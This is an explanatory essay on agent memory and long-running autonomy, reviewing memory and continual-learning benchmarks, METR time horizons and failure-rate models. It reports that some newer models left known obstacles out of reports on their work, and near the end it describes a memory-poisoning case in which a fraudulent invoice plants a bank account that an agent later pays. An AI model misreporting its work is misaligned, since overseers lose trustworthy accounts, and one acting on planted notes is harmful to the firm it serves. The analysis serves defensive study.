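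Then somebody has to test each new version. An update that improves freight entries might make the agent worse at payroll, or weaken its training to refuse a fraudulent payment. Fan and colleagues say that a person should confirm every model that a model makes of itself, after tests of safety as well as skill. Their own evaluation used 490 problems with eight answers each, and it could still only place the best edit's gain somewhere between 5.0 and 8.1 points. A company that ran a test of that size on monthly updates for 1,000 customers would need

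1,000 × 12 × 490 × 8 ≈ 47 million answers a year

and would still miss many small losses. Automated tests could cover much of this, but a person could hardly review 12,000 new models a year with any care.

Mowshowitz's point that training must be repeated for each new base model applies to add-on weights too. A set of LoRA weights corrects one particular W and doesn't work with a different one, so the customer would have to keep the records behind every update. SEAL suggests a partial solution, since lists written by GPT-4.1 worked well as training material for a different model. A firm could therefore keep its lessons as text and train each new model on them. The text would then be the firm's lasting memory, though the temporary copy in each model's weights may work better.

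These problems shrink if customers share one set of weights and the company updates it rarely. But companies already do something close to that when they release a new version, and the shared weights would leave out most of what is particular to one wholesaler.

The documented memory features of Claude Code and ChatGPT avoid all of this by storing information as text, so neither depends on weights that change as people use the model. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described the normal life of a language model as being "trained once, frozen and deployed", though that describes general practice and doesn't rule out exceptions.

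## Whether stored experience makes agents better at later work

In April, the wholesaler's owner might ask her agent which haulier gave a credit in March for damaged goods. A correct answer shows that the agent stored the fact and retrieved it, but not that April's month-end close will go any better than March's.

Researchers use two kinds of test. In a recall test, a system receives the record of earlier work and answers questions about it. In an improvement test, an agent does a series of related jobs, and researchers measure whether the early ones help with the later ones. Improvement is harder to test because an agent that scores well on the tenth job might simply have been good at such jobs from the start. Researchers need to know how the same agent would have done on that job without the first nine.

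### Searching a year of records

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a very large recall test, *LongMemEval-V2*, from recordings of agents working on customised websites, including an online shop's administration pages and ServiceNow, a system that companies use for internal requests. They wrote 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer, such as what a page contains, how a routine task works on that site, or which problem keeps coming up there. Some questions contain a false assumption that the system being tested has to spot.

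In the larger version, each question comes with about 500 records of earlier runs, or 115 million tokens. That is more than twice the 50 million tokens assumed earlier for an agent's year at the wholesaler. On average, a question requires evidence from only one or two of those runs. The memory system selects up to 200,000 tokens as relevant and passes them to a fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, which writes the answer.

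| Method | Correct answers | Time to search |
|---|---|---|
| No stored records | 1.3% | none |
| Best simple similarity search | 48.5% | under a second |
| Similarity search over separate stores of observations, events and notes | 57.8% | about 26 seconds |
| OpenAI's Codex agent searching files | 69.3% | about 3 minutes |
| Codex with instructions and search tools for this job | 72.5% | about 2 minutes |

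These results support letting an agent do its own searching, though that takes far longer. Some of the Codex agents' lead may come from the model, because they ran on GPT-5.4-mini while the similarity-search systems used Qwen3.5-9B.

Systems did worst on questions about recurring problems, in which an inexperienced worker sends a message and a screenshot and the system has to recognise which past problem applies. The best method overall got fewer than half of these right. In a separate trial, Wu and colleagues gave Codex exactly the runs that contained the answers, and it got only 51.7 per cent right, compared with 98.6 per cent for questions about fixed facts. The percentages for recurring problems are rough, because the scores move in steps of about 3.4 points, which implies only about 29 such questions. Still, the agent gained little of this knowledge from having the right records, and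 it is the kind of knowledge that makes the bookkeeper valuable.

### What gets lost in storage

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) investigated why memory systems fail in *AMA-Bench*. They collected logs of agents doing six kinds of work, including programming, web browsing and database queries, and wrote 2,496 questions about them. The logs average 57,000 tokens, so a model can read a typical one in full. The researchers tested a range of memory systems on the same model, Qwen3-32B, and many did worse than the model did when it just read the log.

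Developers designed most of these systems for conversation, where a summary can safely drop a lot of filler. An agent's log is mostly tables, code and error messages, where any line might matter. Each action also changes what the agent can do next, and a summary easily loses that connection. For example, a summary of the wholesaler's books might accurately record that the agent "entered freight costs in February and March" but omit that the March entry should have cancelled the February one. An agent reading it couldn't tell whether the estimate is still open.

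Similarity search causes further losses, because it often fails to find the evidence it needs in machine-generated records.

Zhao and colleagues built a system that stores events in a graph, with links from causes to effects, and also lets the model search by keyword. It answered 57.22 per cent of the questions, and they report that it beat the strongest existing memory system by 11.16 per cent. GPT 5.2, a commercial model, reached 72.26 per cent, but it is a different model from the one their system used, so the gap between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

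Relying on condensed records also lowered performance in the larger test. When Wu and colleagues removed the raw observations from their three-store system, leaving only events and notes, its score on the 115-million-token version fell from 57.0 to 33.5 per cent. This supports keeping the full record on disk alongside any summary.

### Measuring what experience adds

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured improvement directly. They gave agents series of related jobs in six fields: fixing software, monitoring radio channels, forecasting a disease, querying a database, playing poker and predicting sales. Each series has a hidden pattern that the agent can discover as it goes. For example, a poker opponent might call every bet. The researchers ran each agent once through the jobs with its experience available, and again with every job as a fresh start. The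 gain on job t is

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(without experience)

where r is the agent's score on that job. A hard job is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out. To compare different kinds of work, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

G = (R_with − R_without) / (R_max − R_without)

Here each R is an average score over the series, and R_max is the highest score the researchers consider possible.

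In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. The column names are obscure, and one product group stores its prices in cents while the others use dollars. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8.

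Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 scored a total of 22.053 with experience and 8.200 without it. The maximum is 40, and the calculation works equally well with totals:

G = (22.053 − 8.200) / (40 − 8.200) = 13.853 / 31.8 ≈ 43.6 per cent

Experience gave the agent about 44 per cent of the available improvement. Part of this gain came from saving time, because the agent no longer had to rediscover where the prices were. Experience also helped agents get answers right, since those without it often scored zero.

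Averaged over all six fields, the normalised gains were much smaller:

| Model | Whole history kept in context | Notepad the model writes itself | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | |

Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant for the next. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each job. It cost about $63 to run on a full set of tasks, more than any other system.

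Asawa and colleagues' headline finding, which Snorkel AI reported, is that plain in-context learning beat systems dedicated to managing memory. This holds for the best system overall, but not for every model. Mem0 and plain context tied with GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored slightly higher than plain context, although the margins of error overlap. The margins also understate the uncertainty, because the researchers averaged most systems over five runs with experience but ran the no-experience comparison only once.

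The test also favored plain context because its series are short. Each contains between 12 and 120 jobs, so a model can keep all or most of the history in its context. An agent that had worked at the wholesaler for a year would instead have to condense or search its records, and the test doesn't show which way of doing that would work best at that length.

### When experience misleads

The sales series is the closest to the wholesaler's business. The agent forecasts demand for a chain of three furniture shops, but each year it sees only one shop's sales for the previous year. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad scored 10.073 out of 12, compared with 4.283 without experience, a gain of 75 per cent. The score measures forecast accuracy, so the work did improve. However, the agent could also save old sales data and its own forecasting code between years. A person with four years of figures will usually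 forecast better than the same person with one, even if she has learned nothing about forecasting. The gain measure doesn't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of getting better at forecasting.

Stored experience can also make an agent perform worse. In the poker series, the same model with the same notepad won about 115 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) over 120 hands, compared with about 317 when it started every hand fresh. Its opponents followed fixed rules, so remembering how they behaved should have helped.

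Asawa and colleagues found agents reading too much into the latest result. In one sales run, an agent scored 0.945 out of 1, decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, and forecast roughly 230 sales in each of the next five years. After the next score, it decided that it had underestimated demand for the bed and forecast 321 sales, rising to 580 four years later. An agent at the wholesaler could likewise overreact to the haulier's bills, changing its estimate every month because of one invoice.

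Other agents relied on outdated information for too long. Halfway through the database series, the researchers changed the database, for instance by adding a column of updated prices while leaving the old one in place. The agents often had difficulty dropping what they had learned earlier, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. A bookkeeping agent with a year of notes on tax rules would have the same problem if the rules changed.

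Sometimes an agent had the right information but didn't use it. In the disease series, one agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a study that recorded only some of their characteristics. It had seen evidence on the missing characteristics in earlier studies, but decided that those groups "don't apply here" and gave the same three figures for 28 of them. Better storage wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't see that what it knew was relevant.

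### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses tasks that are closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles in 12 fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task has five assignments, or levels, and an agent has to pass each one to reach the next.

In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. It first works out which later bug fixes affect the chip. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes and tests them, and prepares evidence for a security review. Finally, it writes a notice to customers about chips the company has already sold. The third level uses a finding from the first, and the last level reruns tests from the second and fourth.

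Each of the 17 set-ups combined a model with fixed weights and a harness that kept its notes and skills through all 120 tasks, which every agent did in the same order. In one run, agents could submit work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which category of requirements it had missed and could try once more.

The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.17 per cent of levels with one submission and 47.67 per cent with feedback and a second try. In the second run, it finished 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3 per cent). The median improvement between the two runs was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.00 to 40.17 per cent of levels and from 8 to 23 finished ladders.

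These numbers measure how hard the work is as well as how much the agents learn. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the checklists grow from an average of 18.74 items on the first level to 36.83 on the fifth. Suppose an agent learns nothing and always has a 98 per cent chance of getting an item right, independently of the others. On a ladder of average length, its chances are

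first level: 0.98^18.74 ≈ 68 per cent

fifth level, if it gets there: 0.98^36.83 ≈ 48 per cent

all five levels: 0.98^134.4 ≈ 7 per cent

In the run with feedback, the median system passed the first level on 62.5 per cent of tasks and all five levels on 8.3 per cent. An agent that cannot learn could produce roughly the same results.

*Continual Learning Exam* reports one set of figures that looks more like learning, but they could also rise because the tasks an agent is still working on at later levels are mostly the ones that suit it. Among tasks on which an agent had passed the first level, the median pass rate on the second was 55 per cent. Among tasks on which it had passed the fourth, the median pass rate on the fifth was 80 per cent. Suppose an agent that learns nothing has a 90 per cent chance of passing each level on 60 easy tasks and a 30 per cent chance on 60 hard ones. Of the tasks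 on which it reached the second level, it would pass that level on about 75 per cent, and of those on which it reached the fifth, about 89 per cent. The late figures also come from very few tasks, with a median of 14 at the last step.

Levels that an agent never reaches count as failures, so an agent that gets one checklist item wrong on the first level scores zero out of five, even if it could have done the rest. Even with feedback, the median system passed at most one level on 80 of the 120 tasks, so on most tasks the agents had little or no earlier success to build on.

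The gain from feedback is hard to interpret too, because the agents got advice and an extra attempt at the same time. If failures on the first level were pure chance, a second try alone would have raised the median pass rate from 55 to about 80 per cent, but it rose only to 62.5. Most agents that failed seem to have had a real problem with the assignment, and knowing the category of the mistake often didn't solve it. This is some evidence for Greenblatt's view that models learn little from each correction.

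The researchers note that it would help to compare against a run that clears the agent's notes before every task and keeps everything else the same, but they don't report one. Such a run would be fairly cheap, since the more expensive of the two Opus 5 runs cost $721. It would not measure what carries over within a ladder, though, where the most useful experience should be. Measuring that would require clearing the notes between levels but leaving the files in place. The files matter because 88 of the 120 ladders refer to documents from earlier levels, and the simulated office software keeps its records throughout a ladder, so an agent might pass the fourth level by reading what it filed on the third.

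The harness, which is the software around the model, made a large difference. With feedback, the same six models passed an average of 28.17 per cent of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.75 per cent in OpenClaw, two harnesses that anyone can download. Some of the gap may come from better use of experience, but a harness also controls the agent's tools and how long it works, and Hermes-Agent used nearly twice as many tokens as OpenClaw.

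A newer model didn't always help. With one submission per level and the same harness, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 25.33 per cent of levels and its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 21.17 per cent. This comparison covers only one family of small models, but it weakens the argument that a company can rely on the next release to make better use of its existing notes.

An AI grader checked all the submissions. In a sample of 732 checklist items from 60 submissions, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 96.86 per cent, leaving about 23 disagreements. That is a good rate for single items, but one wrong verdict can fail a whole level, so some of the recorded failures may be grading errors.

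### Taking the hints away

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether experience with one problem helps with a different one. An agent hears an odd story and can ask up to 20 questions to discover what really happened. It scores up to 70 points for a correct explanation and up to 30 for asking few questions.

Each agent works through seven stories in a row. At first it gets a hint, the opening of a model conversation about the current story. The hint gets shorter with each story, and there is none for the seventh. After each story, the agent sees the solution and its own score, and these records stay in its context. The researchers compare its result on the seventh story with the same model's result on that story when it has seen no earlier ones.

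| Model | No earlier stories | After six stories | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.62 | 44.42 | +2.80 | −2.55 to +9.76 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.49 | 37.06 | +12.57 | +7.42 to +20.00 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.21 | 36.29 | +4.08 | −0.84 to +9.75 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.38 | 18.54 | −3.84 | −22.45 to +4.34 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.40 | 15.33 | +5.93 | −1.33 to +14.26 |

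Only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly improved. Four of the five averages went up, so experience may have helped other models a little, but seven stories are too few to detect a small effect. Kimi's result is especially uncertain because only 37 of its 84 planned comparisons produced usable scores.

With hints, Qwen scored an average of 50.06 points more than with no help, and it lost about three quarters of that gain when the hints stopped. The other models lost even more of theirs. The drop is less serious than it sounds, because the hint for the first story was the entire model conversation about that story, so a high score there mainly shows that the agent could read. The comparison on the seventh story is better evidence of learning. After six solved examples, most of these models still had trouble asking useful questions without help. They repeated guesses that the host had already rejected, or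 stopped after finding one plausible twist.

A second experiment compared two ways of teaching an agent after it had tried a mathematical programming problem. The agent received either the correct answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, then tried a new problem that needed the same method. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94 per cent of the new problems when it had received the explanation and code, but only 6 per cent when it had received just the answer. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 78 and 34 per cent. Three of the seven models solved none of the new problems after receiving the answer alone.

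Some of this gap is unsurprising, because an agent with the code can adapt it to the new problem without understanding the method. The answer alone also helped, but less than the full lesson. On problems that GPT-5.4 answered under every condition, it got 56.5 per cent right with no lesson, 73.9 per cent after seeing only an answer and 95.7 per cent after the full lesson.

For the wholesaler, this suggests that an agent's notes should contain procedures. If the owner only corrects the freight balance, the agent has to work out what it did wrong, which these models were bad at. It can probably follow the rule next month if she explains that the invoice has to cancel the estimate. This fits Patel's complaint, because his human editors could learn just from knowing that a clip had turned out dull.

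Cheng and colleagues also had agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. For each decision, the agent saw the current state of the business and summaries of up to eight recent steps. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro kept trying to stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three of its five runs it eventually found something that worked and recovered, and in the other two it went bankrupt. Its average result went from a loss of $3.34 a day in the first three months to a profit of $2.83 a day in the last three. Kimi K2.6's average profit fell from $5.89 a day to $2.86 over the same period, as it waited more and restocked less. The researchers didn't run the same models without the summaries, so these changes can't be attributed to memory.

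### From a few dozen jobs to a year at one firm

The tests indicate that stored experience can make agents with fixed weights better at later work, sometimes much better. It helps most when the agent can reuse a fact or procedure directly, such as where to find prices in a database. The benefit is smaller and less reliable when the agent has to work out a general lesson from its own successes and failures, and some agents would have done better without the stored experience.

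Asawa and colleagues' measure of gain is a small version of the trial proposed earlier, which would vary only the agents' memory. But the jobs in their tests are short and similar, and in most fields the agent gets useful feedback almost immediately. In *Continual Learning Exam*, Opus 5 averaged about half an hour on each ladder, including the many that ended early, and then moved on to another profession. A bookkeeper closes the same company's books 12 times a year and may not hear about a mistake until the auditor finds it months later. Such repetition could make learning easier for an agent than it was in these tests, but late feedback and a buildup of outdated notes could make it harder.

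The results are also specific to the models tested. Asawa and colleagues tested models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The newer Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 appear only in *Continual Learning Exam*, which has no run without memory to compare against. These studies therefore can't show whether the gain from experience is growing from one generation of models to the next. In Asawa and colleagues' study, the larger and more recent Opus 4.7 gained less from plain context than Sonnet 4.6, 19.5 per cent against 25.4 per cent.

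None of the agents in the three tests of improvement changed its weights as it worked, so Patel's objection to a better notes file still stands. An agent that learns in its weights could take all three tests.

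## Whether an agent with memory could be left alone with a task for days

Those tests used short jobs, but the wholesaler's owner might want to hand over the monthly close on Monday and not look at it until Thursday. By then, a wrong entry from Monday afternoon could have affected three days of work.

### What a time horizon measures

Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method, which uses more than a hundred automatically marked tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR estimates the human time by paying skilled people to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The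 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50 per cent.

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked four times as fast as a person, day and night, would get through 288 hours of human work in three days, so letting an agent run for three days is a much bigger test than giving it three days of a person's work.

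*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May, at 16 hours or more. It warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

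On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. An agent working alone for days has to make many judgements, such as which of twenty open queries is worth chasing, with nobody there to check them.

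Figures for the newest models are often extrapolations. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, without timing the models on tasks of that length.

The measured horizons are also uncertain because the human completion times behind them are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about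 5 hours or about 28. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

### A comparison with newcomers

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. It makes its tasks self-contained so that neither the person nor the agent needs to know a project's history.

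A time horizon therefore doesn't measure accumulated familiarity. The agent's six attempts are independent, so nothing it learns in one can help with the next. Even perfect memory between sessions wouldn't change its score.

The measure does test whether an agent can keep track of its work within a single task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. By contrast, METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. On that reasoning, the wholesaler's year of monthly closes is closer to a six-hour task done 12 times than to a 72-hour task, even though the bookkeeper relies partly on what she learned from the first 11 closes when she does December's.

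*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* suggested in 2025 that METR's tasks might happen not to need much memory, and METR's description of its design supports that suspicion. This limits what a long horizon can show about a job that depends on knowing the company, though it isn't a flaw in the measure, which aims to be fair to both sides.

METR thinks its task times are probably longer than a professional would need for equivalent work in their own job, where the work is familiar. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers. At that extreme, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to little more than an hour of the expert's time.

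### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing steps together than with any single step. The simplest model of this assumes that the agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every hour of it. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

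P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours has about a 5.6 per cent chance of failing in each hour. On a task that takes a person a full working week, its chance of success is

2^(−40/12) ≈ 10 per cent

If bookkeeping were as hard for the agent as METR's tasks, it would get one six-hour close right about 71 per cent of the time. It would get all 12 of a year's closes right in one year out of 64. It would need a horizon of about 124 hours to complete a 40-hour task 80 per cent of the time.

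The result is very sensitive to h. Across ErnestScribbler's range for h of about 5 to 28 hours, the chance of finishing the 40-hour task rises from about 0.5 per cent to 37 per cent.

The model also makes a prediction that METR's data can test. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

Every agent's 80 per cent horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's measurements for three models are below. tdo (2025) relayed the figures for o3 and GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong.

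| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

All three ratios are lower than predicted. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50 per cent horizon tripled while the 80 per cent horizon grew by about a third. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours, which is at most a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. That ratio is closer to the prediction but still below it.

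### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

The constant-failure model goes wrong mainly because it treats all tasks of the same length alike. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3 per cent of the time.

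This partly answers Narayanan's question about whether agents fail predictably, since only some of GPT-5's failures were predictable. A firm could run repeated trials to find out which tasks its agent always completes, but it would also find many that the agent completes only sometimes.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a very low ratio even if the agent's failure rate on each task is constant. Take an agent with a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success on tasks of t hours is

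P(t) = ½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/100)

This agent's 50 per cent horizon is about 4.9 hours, and its 80 per cent horizon is about 44 minutes, or 0.15 times as long. It would finish about 38 per cent of 40-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half. The simple model, given only the 4.9-hour horizon, predicts that the agent would finish less than half a per cent of them.

METR's own curve allows for this, because it has a second number, β, for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form it is

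P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve fits both of Opus 4.5's horizons when β ≈ 0.58, which gives the model a 22 per cent chance of success on a 40-hour task, compared with 0.3 per cent under the constant-failure model. METR has too few tasks of that length to show which estimate is closer, and the owner can't tell from averages like these whether her own 40-hour task is one of the easy ones.

The 80 per cent horizons in the table may also be less precise than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, though difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range. All three 80 per cent horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in an agent's success rate could move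 its horizon by many minutes.

### Checkpoints, retries and repairs

An agent that saves its progress doesn't have to lose 40 hours of work because of one mistake. It could divide the task into ten pieces of four hours, check each piece, and go back to the last good checkpoint if something is wrong. With a 12-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, its chance p of completing a piece correctly is about 79 per cent. If its check catches a share c of the failures and it can retry each piece once, that chance becomes

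p × (1 + (1 − p)c)

Raising this to the tenth power gives its chance of getting the whole task right:

| Share of failures the check catches | Chance of completing 40 hours correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half | 26% |
| 80 per cent | 46% |
| All | 65% |

A second retry with a perfect check would raise the last figure to about 92 per cent. So an agent could work reliably for much longer than its horizon suggests if it can tell when it has failed, but Greenblatt thinks models are bad at this. The table's figures also depend on a retry having as good a chance as the first attempt. On the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, saving its progress and trying again would probably have achieved little without outside help.

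Agents also repair some mistakes as they go. If an agent makes e serious mistakes an hour and repairs a share r of them, its half-life is

h = ln 2 / (e(1 − r))

With one such mistake an hour, an agent that repairs 94 per cent of them has a half-life of about 11.6 hours. Repairing 97 per cent raises it to about 23 hours. A small improvement in error correction can therefore double the horizon even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives this some support, attributing the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

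Notes help with both checkpoints and repairs, because the agent can use them in a later session to see where to resume and which fixes it has already tried. If knowing the company also halved the agent's failure rate, a 12-hour horizon would become 24 hours, and the chance of completing the 40-hour task without retries would rise from 10 to about 31 per cent. Tests of stored experience have had mixed results, which give no reason to assume such a large improvement, and a wrong note could raise the failure rate instead.

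Some actions also have no checkpoint. Restoring Monday's notes and ledger won't bring back a payment that the agent sent on Tuesday.

### Long runs and the people behind them

OpenAI's researchers give agents work from their own projects, which is closer to ordinary employment than METR's self-contained tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often the agents finished without help:

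| Human time for the task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents improved quickly, but in October they still couldn't finish most half-day to full-day tasks without help. OpenAI's earlier report, from September, found that people stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. So a claim that an agent "completed" a day's work doesn't show how much help it had.

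These results also test the constant-failure model, under which doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The October success rate of 46 per cent on the shorter tasks therefore predicts 21 per cent on the longer ones, but the agents managed 35 per cent. In March they managed 13 per cent, against a prediction of about 5 per cent. Agents again lose less from extra length than the model predicts, though researchers may hand over different kinds of work when the task is long.

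Success rates varied widely by the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one, and 25 per cent that required code for running finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would complete all three about 7 per cent of the time. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents did better on communication (69 per cent) and analysis (58 per cent) than on building research infrastructure (43 per cent).

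At the higher standard of 80 per cent success, Naam calculates that agents can handle real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Both are far below the 4 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview. A lack of memory might explain some of this gap, because the researchers know their projects and the agents may not. But METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, which real work often lacks. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when someone judges the whole result and not only whether it passes the tests.

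Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff similarly told METR's investigators that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. There were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Some longer runs have worked. In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. Porting suits agents because they can run the old and new programs side by side and treat most differences as mistakes. Most office work has no existing correct version to compare against. The project's length also doesn't show how long the agents worked alone, since engineers could have been answering questions and restarting them throughout.

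Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measures longer runs in tokens. The newsletter's testers, who had early access to OpenAI's model, claimed that it stayed coherent over "billions" of tokens in a single thread. If that count includes text that the harness resent at every step, it overstates the length of the run. An agent that resends an average of 500,000 tokens per step reaches a billion after 2,000 steps. That would still be a long run, but enthusiastic testers' impressions don't show how often such runs ended with correct work or how much the testers guided the model.

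The owner may also have trouble telling when a run has gone badly. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often needed close supervision because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of human effort to correct. According to OpenAI's November system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If an agent also leaves obstacles out of its notes, it will start its next session without that information.

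### Work that gets harder as it goes on

If the failure rate is constant, hour 40 is no riskier than hour 1. In long programming projects, later hours may be riskier because the agent has to build on its own earlier code. In SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark, agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements change. Their code tended to become more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up in a few hard-to-change parts. Such code can pass its current tests and still make later changes harder.

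Bookkeeping can deteriorate in a similar way. An agent might create a new supplier record whenever a name is spelled slightly differently, leaving one haulier with three accounts. The totals would still be right, but the agent might never match a credit on one account to the invoice on another, and every later search would have to cover all three.

This decline is compatible with agents doing better on long tasks than the constant-failure model predicts. Each project can get riskier as the mess builds up, while the long tasks that agents complete are mostly those that suited them from the start. METR's data on finished tasks can't separate the two effects. A more direct test would be to give agents the same new assignment, starting some from a clean project and others from one that another agent has worked on for weeks.

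Better memory might slow the decline if the notes include the reasons for the project's current structure. It could also preserve a bad structure if the agent reads in its notes that the company works this way and copies it.

### False notes that stay

If an agent without lasting memory misreads an email, it may do one task badly, but it starts the next session without the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes how memory makes such errors persist.

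The difference can be large even if mistakes are rare. Let an agent write a false note in 1 per cent of its sessions, and let every false note stay in the store. Over 250 sessions, the share that start or end with at least one false note in the store averages about

1 − (1/250) Σₙ 0.99ⁿ ≈ 64 per cent

where n runs from 1 to 250. If somebody removes all the false notes after every 20 sessions, the average falls to about 10 per cent. Not every session will use the false note, of course, but a mistake about the company's tax status could affect a great many of them.

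Someone can also plant a false note on purpose. A fraudster might send the wholesaler an invoice with a line saying that the haulier's bank account has changed. If the agent saves the new account number in March, it may send a payment there in May. Filtering the messages that arrive in May wouldn't help, because the false account number would already be in the agent's memory.

Ding and colleagues give six properties to examine in anything an agent stores. For the haulier's new account number, they would lead to questions like these:

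| Property | Question about the account number |
|---|---|
| Authority | What allows this note to influence a payment? |
| Scope | Which tasks and users may rely on it? |
| Mutability | Can later information replace it? |
| Provenance | Who supplied it, and when? |
| Recoverability | Can the owner undo what the agent did because of it? |
| Actionability | Is it evidence to weigh or an instruction to carry out? |

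The agent would get full marks on a recall test for accurately repeating the fraudster's number. Many ordinary notes have the same weakness, since a plain text file doesn't record who supplied a fact or what the agent may do with it.

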